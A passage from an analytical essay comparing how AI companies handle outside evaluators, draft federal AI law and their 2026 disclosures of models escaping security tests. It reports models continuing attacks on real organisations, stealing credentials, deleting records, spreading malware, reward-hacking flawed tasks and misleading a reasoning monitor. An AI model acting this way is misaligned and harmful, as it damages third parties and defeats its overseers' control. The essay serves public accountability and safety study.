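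|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | One narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third, METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

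For METR, this comes close to what Amodei promised. A company will think harder about deleting an embarrassing passage if the evaluator can say publicly that the deletion was unjustified. Outsiders also have some chance of hearing about unpublished safety work, because METR could notice an important finding that Anthropic hadn't written up. However, METR's right to publish covers its own assessments and doesn't oblige Anthropic to release its research.

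Evaluators may also censor themselves, even when a contract denies the company a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer. They told Reuters that they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that a wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for access.

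The choice of evaluators raises a similar concern. Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, which belongs to the large consultancy Accenture. The evaluators' letter says an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the AI company, so readers would need to know what else Accenture does with Anthropic.

By 30 November, embedded evaluators had begun work, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now also wanted legislation to include them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi called the original commitment excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies with intellectual property to protect weren't giving evaluators everything an employee would see. The exclusion of model design supports that criticism.

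The same month, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. It found the claim more believable because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A safety report doesn't usually carry that risk, but an evaluator with such access inside the company could check the dates.

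An independent report can correct a company's spin, but even an evaluator with the best publication terms has the same imperfect tests as everyone else. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test.

### Google DeepMind and Meta on outside evaluators

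Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have promised evaluators the right to publish without approval. Google and Meta signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, in which companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But the accord didn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep a report private and still comply.

Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposal, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* names only OpenAI as matching the commitment on evaluators. The evaluators' letter cites encouraging posts from the heads of several companies, including Hassabis, but none from Meta.

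In his essay for the DeepMind Institute, Hassabis instead proposed an American-led standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Cadena 3 reports that the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Passing might later become a legal requirement. Such a body could be more independent than an evaluator the company chooses, and it would treat competitors alike. But it would mainly examine models shortly before release, while an embedded evaluator can also watch how a company trains and uses them.

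Google DeepMind has also tried to make test results more trustworthy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial that used cryptographically secure environments to test private models. This could help with the complaint that companies tune their models to known tests, but it doesn't determine who may publish the results.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

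Companies could also lose some of this discretion by law. Several American states had passed AI safety laws by 2026, and Anthropic had supported one of the most important, California's SB 53. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, it required large developers to publish safety policies, disclose their risk analyses and report security incidents within 15 days. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic had also lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

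Many people were therefore surprised when Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would override parts of these state laws. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, said the bill would bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarises Politico's article, gives a similar account.

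Wiblin accurately describes what states would lose, but the draft would also replace the state duties with federal ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and issue public reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

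Much of the criticism concerned the power to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could block one only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need a federal judge's order. Wiblin said each order would expire after 45 days. He also noticed a clause that seemed intended to stop states from halting a model themselves, although a drafting gap meant it had no effect.

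Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, viewed the draft more favourably. He called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought Anthropic might have had a good reason to limit the executive's power, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse it. Anthropic had some grounds for this worry, since the government had forced it to suspend its best models in June. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock also credits the draft with giving auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would.

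Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics publicly. He said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said any limit on state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and should come only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. But he didn't change Anthropic's position on the charge about published safety tests. He defended a common federal standard for "public disclosure of testing and incident reporting", as thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him.

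The position is only a partial reversal. Even when Anthropic backed SB 53, it said that frontier AI was best regulated at the federal level. In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". A single national rule would make different companies' reports easier to compare. But Congress might pass a weak rule and bar states from demanding more.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". If those areas include disclosure, he has moved away from the October draft; otherwise, a state still couldn't require a fuller safety report than Congress does.

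Even under a strong legal duty to publish safety plans, companies would still write the plans themselves. Anthropic has two, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a "Frontier Compliance Framework" that it wrote for SB 53. Calvin called the framework weaker and said it contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. A company can comply with a publication law through its less demanding plan and keep its more ambitious promises in a document it is free to change.

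## How each company disclosed its 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. All three companies had used the same testing firm, the Tel Aviv start-up Irregular. In each case, a setup mistake had left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. The incidents were similar enough to compare directly what each company told the public and how soon.

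The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Developers use them to learn how much a model could help a real attacker. They often run the tests without the public version's safeguards so they can measure everything the model can do.

### How the incidents became public

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

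The Information reported Meta's incident on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it the same day. A spokesperson said Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

Google's incidents took place in May, but the public first heard of them in September, from the Wall Street Journal. Irregular had told Google about them in late July, and Google confirmed them only after the newspaper asked (Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*). Google confirmed the newspaper's report on Friday 18 September (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

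Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It found the missing test records in August while gathering material for METR, according to its 9 September assessment.

| | Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, fourth | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of incident | From April | January | Not disclosed | May |
| Company learned of it | 23–24 July, from its own search | August, from its own search | Late July, from Irregular | Late July, from Irregular |
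| Became public | 30 July | 9 September | 5 August | 18 September |
| Who made it public | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Information, then Meta | Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| What the company published | Post on causes and remedies, then research | Preliminary findings in a longer study | Short statement | Confirmation and comments to the press |

The late-July date for Meta comes from Irregular, which said it told all the affected laboratories then, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic says Irregular didn't know about the open connection until Anthropic found it. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and that search is probably why Meta and Google learned of their own incidents. This is a strong practical argument for disclosing such incidents quickly.

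Anthropic published its disclosure six days after finding its first three incidents. Meta had probably known for less than two weeks when The Information's article appeared, so the timing is poor evidence that it meant to hide anything. Google had known for about seven weeks.

### What Meta and Google said

In a statement of only a few sentences, Meta's spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", said the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service, and promised a "full retrospective" once Meta had all the facts. The Information had also reported that the model altered the other company's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Meta's quoted statement doesn't mention this. Meta doesn't appear to have published the retrospective.

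Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Mark Zuckerberg with 18 sets of questions, which give a good idea of what the statement left out. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked for a timeline, the model's instructions and complete records of the test. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency, whether other Meta models had done anything similar, and whether anyone had watched the test as it ran. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer and called for federal rules on disclosure.

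Google said more than Meta about the outcome. It confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and said the model had done no damage and had disconnected each time after identifying the systems as real. It also said it had told the three companies and federal authorities, whereas Anthropic doesn't say in its July post whether it told any federal agency. But Google and Irregular wouldn't say which version of Gemini was involved, and none of the news reports on the confirmation mentions a technical account by Google. Meta's and Google's disclosures are hard to rank, because Meta promised a report and Google gave more of the basic facts.

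### What Anthropic published

In its July post, Anthropic answered many of the questions that the senator later put to Meta. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but hadn't told them which systems were off limits. It acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner.

The post also contains details that a company might prefer to hide. Claude Opus 4.7 continued attacking one organisation after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where 15 outside systems ran it. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped after concluding that it had reached a real system.

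But Anthropic also presented the incidents favourably. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think they were still in a simulation. It contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, in which the models broke out of a sealed environment.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the precautions the company now expected from outside testers. Testers should confirm that the environment is sealed before every test, and that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. A monitoring system should stop any run that goes beyond its limits. Other developers could adopt these precautions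 without knowing anything more about Claude.

The August post also gives some details of Claude's training, which Anthropic usually keeps private. In the spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped making changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use. Some of these tasks let a model earn a high score by cheating.

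Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, this model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more likely to cause harm, although Anthropic doesn't claim that this fully explains the real incidents.

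### The September correction

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation. It now thought its models had shown two alignment faults. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish the task.

The researchers reached this conclusion partly by "resampling". They went back to a point in the record of an incident, changed some of the evidence the model saw, and let it continue to see whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had carried on simply because it thought nothing was real, stronger evidence should have made more difference.

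When the researchers re-ran the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the good outcome might have been luck.

The researchers then built a simulated version of the test that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Each model had 150 attempts.

| Model | Attempts with at least one severely harmful action |
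|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

These percentages probably overstate how often the models would do harm in practice, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only after concluding, correctly in this case, that the situation was fake in some way. The difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than the exact figures, though Anthropic is cautious about that difference too.

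Another of the September findings was that one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. This could matter to any developer that relies on a model's written reasoning for monitoring, as Google DeepMind's safety team has proposed.

The assessment also made one of the July incidents look worse. In July, Anthropic said Opus 4.7 had taken passwords or similar credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

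Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. It had promised in July to do so within a week, but its wording in September suggests it took longer. It also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential information. Such investigations can be very detailed. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, mentioned in CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, is 91 pages long.

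Anthropic's correction is a reason to be careful about Google's account. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the real websites were part of its test. Anthropic had said much the same about Claude in July, and later admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Google could still be right, but outsiders can't judge that unless it publishes evidence from the test.

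The same is true of Google's claim that Gemini stopped by itself. ETV Bharat says that Claude, by contrast, didn't stop, but one of the Claude models did. Three cases of stopping are better evidence than one, though Google would need to re-run the model to find out how reliably it stops.

### Reasons to wait

A company might delay disclosure to protect the organisations whose systems its model entered, since other attackers could exploit the same weakness before it was fixed. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withholding most of the records. It published its main account without naming the three organisations, but it did so before it had managed to reach one of them, which carried some risk. Google could have published a similar account without names.

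Meta said it was waiting because its investigation was incomplete, which is also a good reason to wait. Anthropic attributed its mistaken explanation and incomplete first search partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. But its early account allowed other companies to look for the same fault, and it corrected the explanation six weeks later. The best approach is probably to publish the basic facts early and wait before explaining why the model behaved as it did. A company that waits should also say when it expects to finish, which Meta didn't do.

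Anthropic and Meta both named the testing firm, Irregular, within days, and Irregular answered reporters' questions, so its contracts evidently allowed at least a basic statement. A contract with a testing firm could still prevent a developer from saying much, because the firm has its own secrets and reputation to protect, but none of the three companies is reported to have given this reason. Irregular also said it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

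Google gave different reasons. It said it didn't need to announce the incidents because they had caused no damage and its safety checks had worked as intended. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which an organisation invites researchers to find and report weaknesses in its systems. I find these reasons weak. Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems, and an incident that does no damage can still reveal a fault that might do damage next time. The three companies also hadn't invited Gemini to test their systems. The bug bounty comparison is a good argument for telling the companies, as Google did, but not for keeping the public uninformed.

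By September, Google also had little left to protect by staying silent, because on 30 July Anthropic had described the fault in Irregular's tests, and on 5 August Irregular had said that no issues remained open. The publication rules reported in 2025 concerned research papers, so they don't explain Google's silence either.

### Differences between the cases

Anthropic disclosed the most, but it also had more to explain. Its models took credentials, deleted records and put harmful software online, while Gemini retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Meta said too little about the effects of its incident for outsiders to judge how serious it was.

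Anthropic found its own incidents and could choose when to announce them. Nobody can know whether Meta would have published an account voluntarily if The Information hadn't reported the story first, but Google said it had decided that an announcement wasn't necessary.

The number of incidents is a poor way to compare the companies, because a company that looks less carefully will usually have fewer to disclose. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most likely to involve internet access, and found no other case as serious. Meta and Google haven't described a search on that scale in their reported comments.
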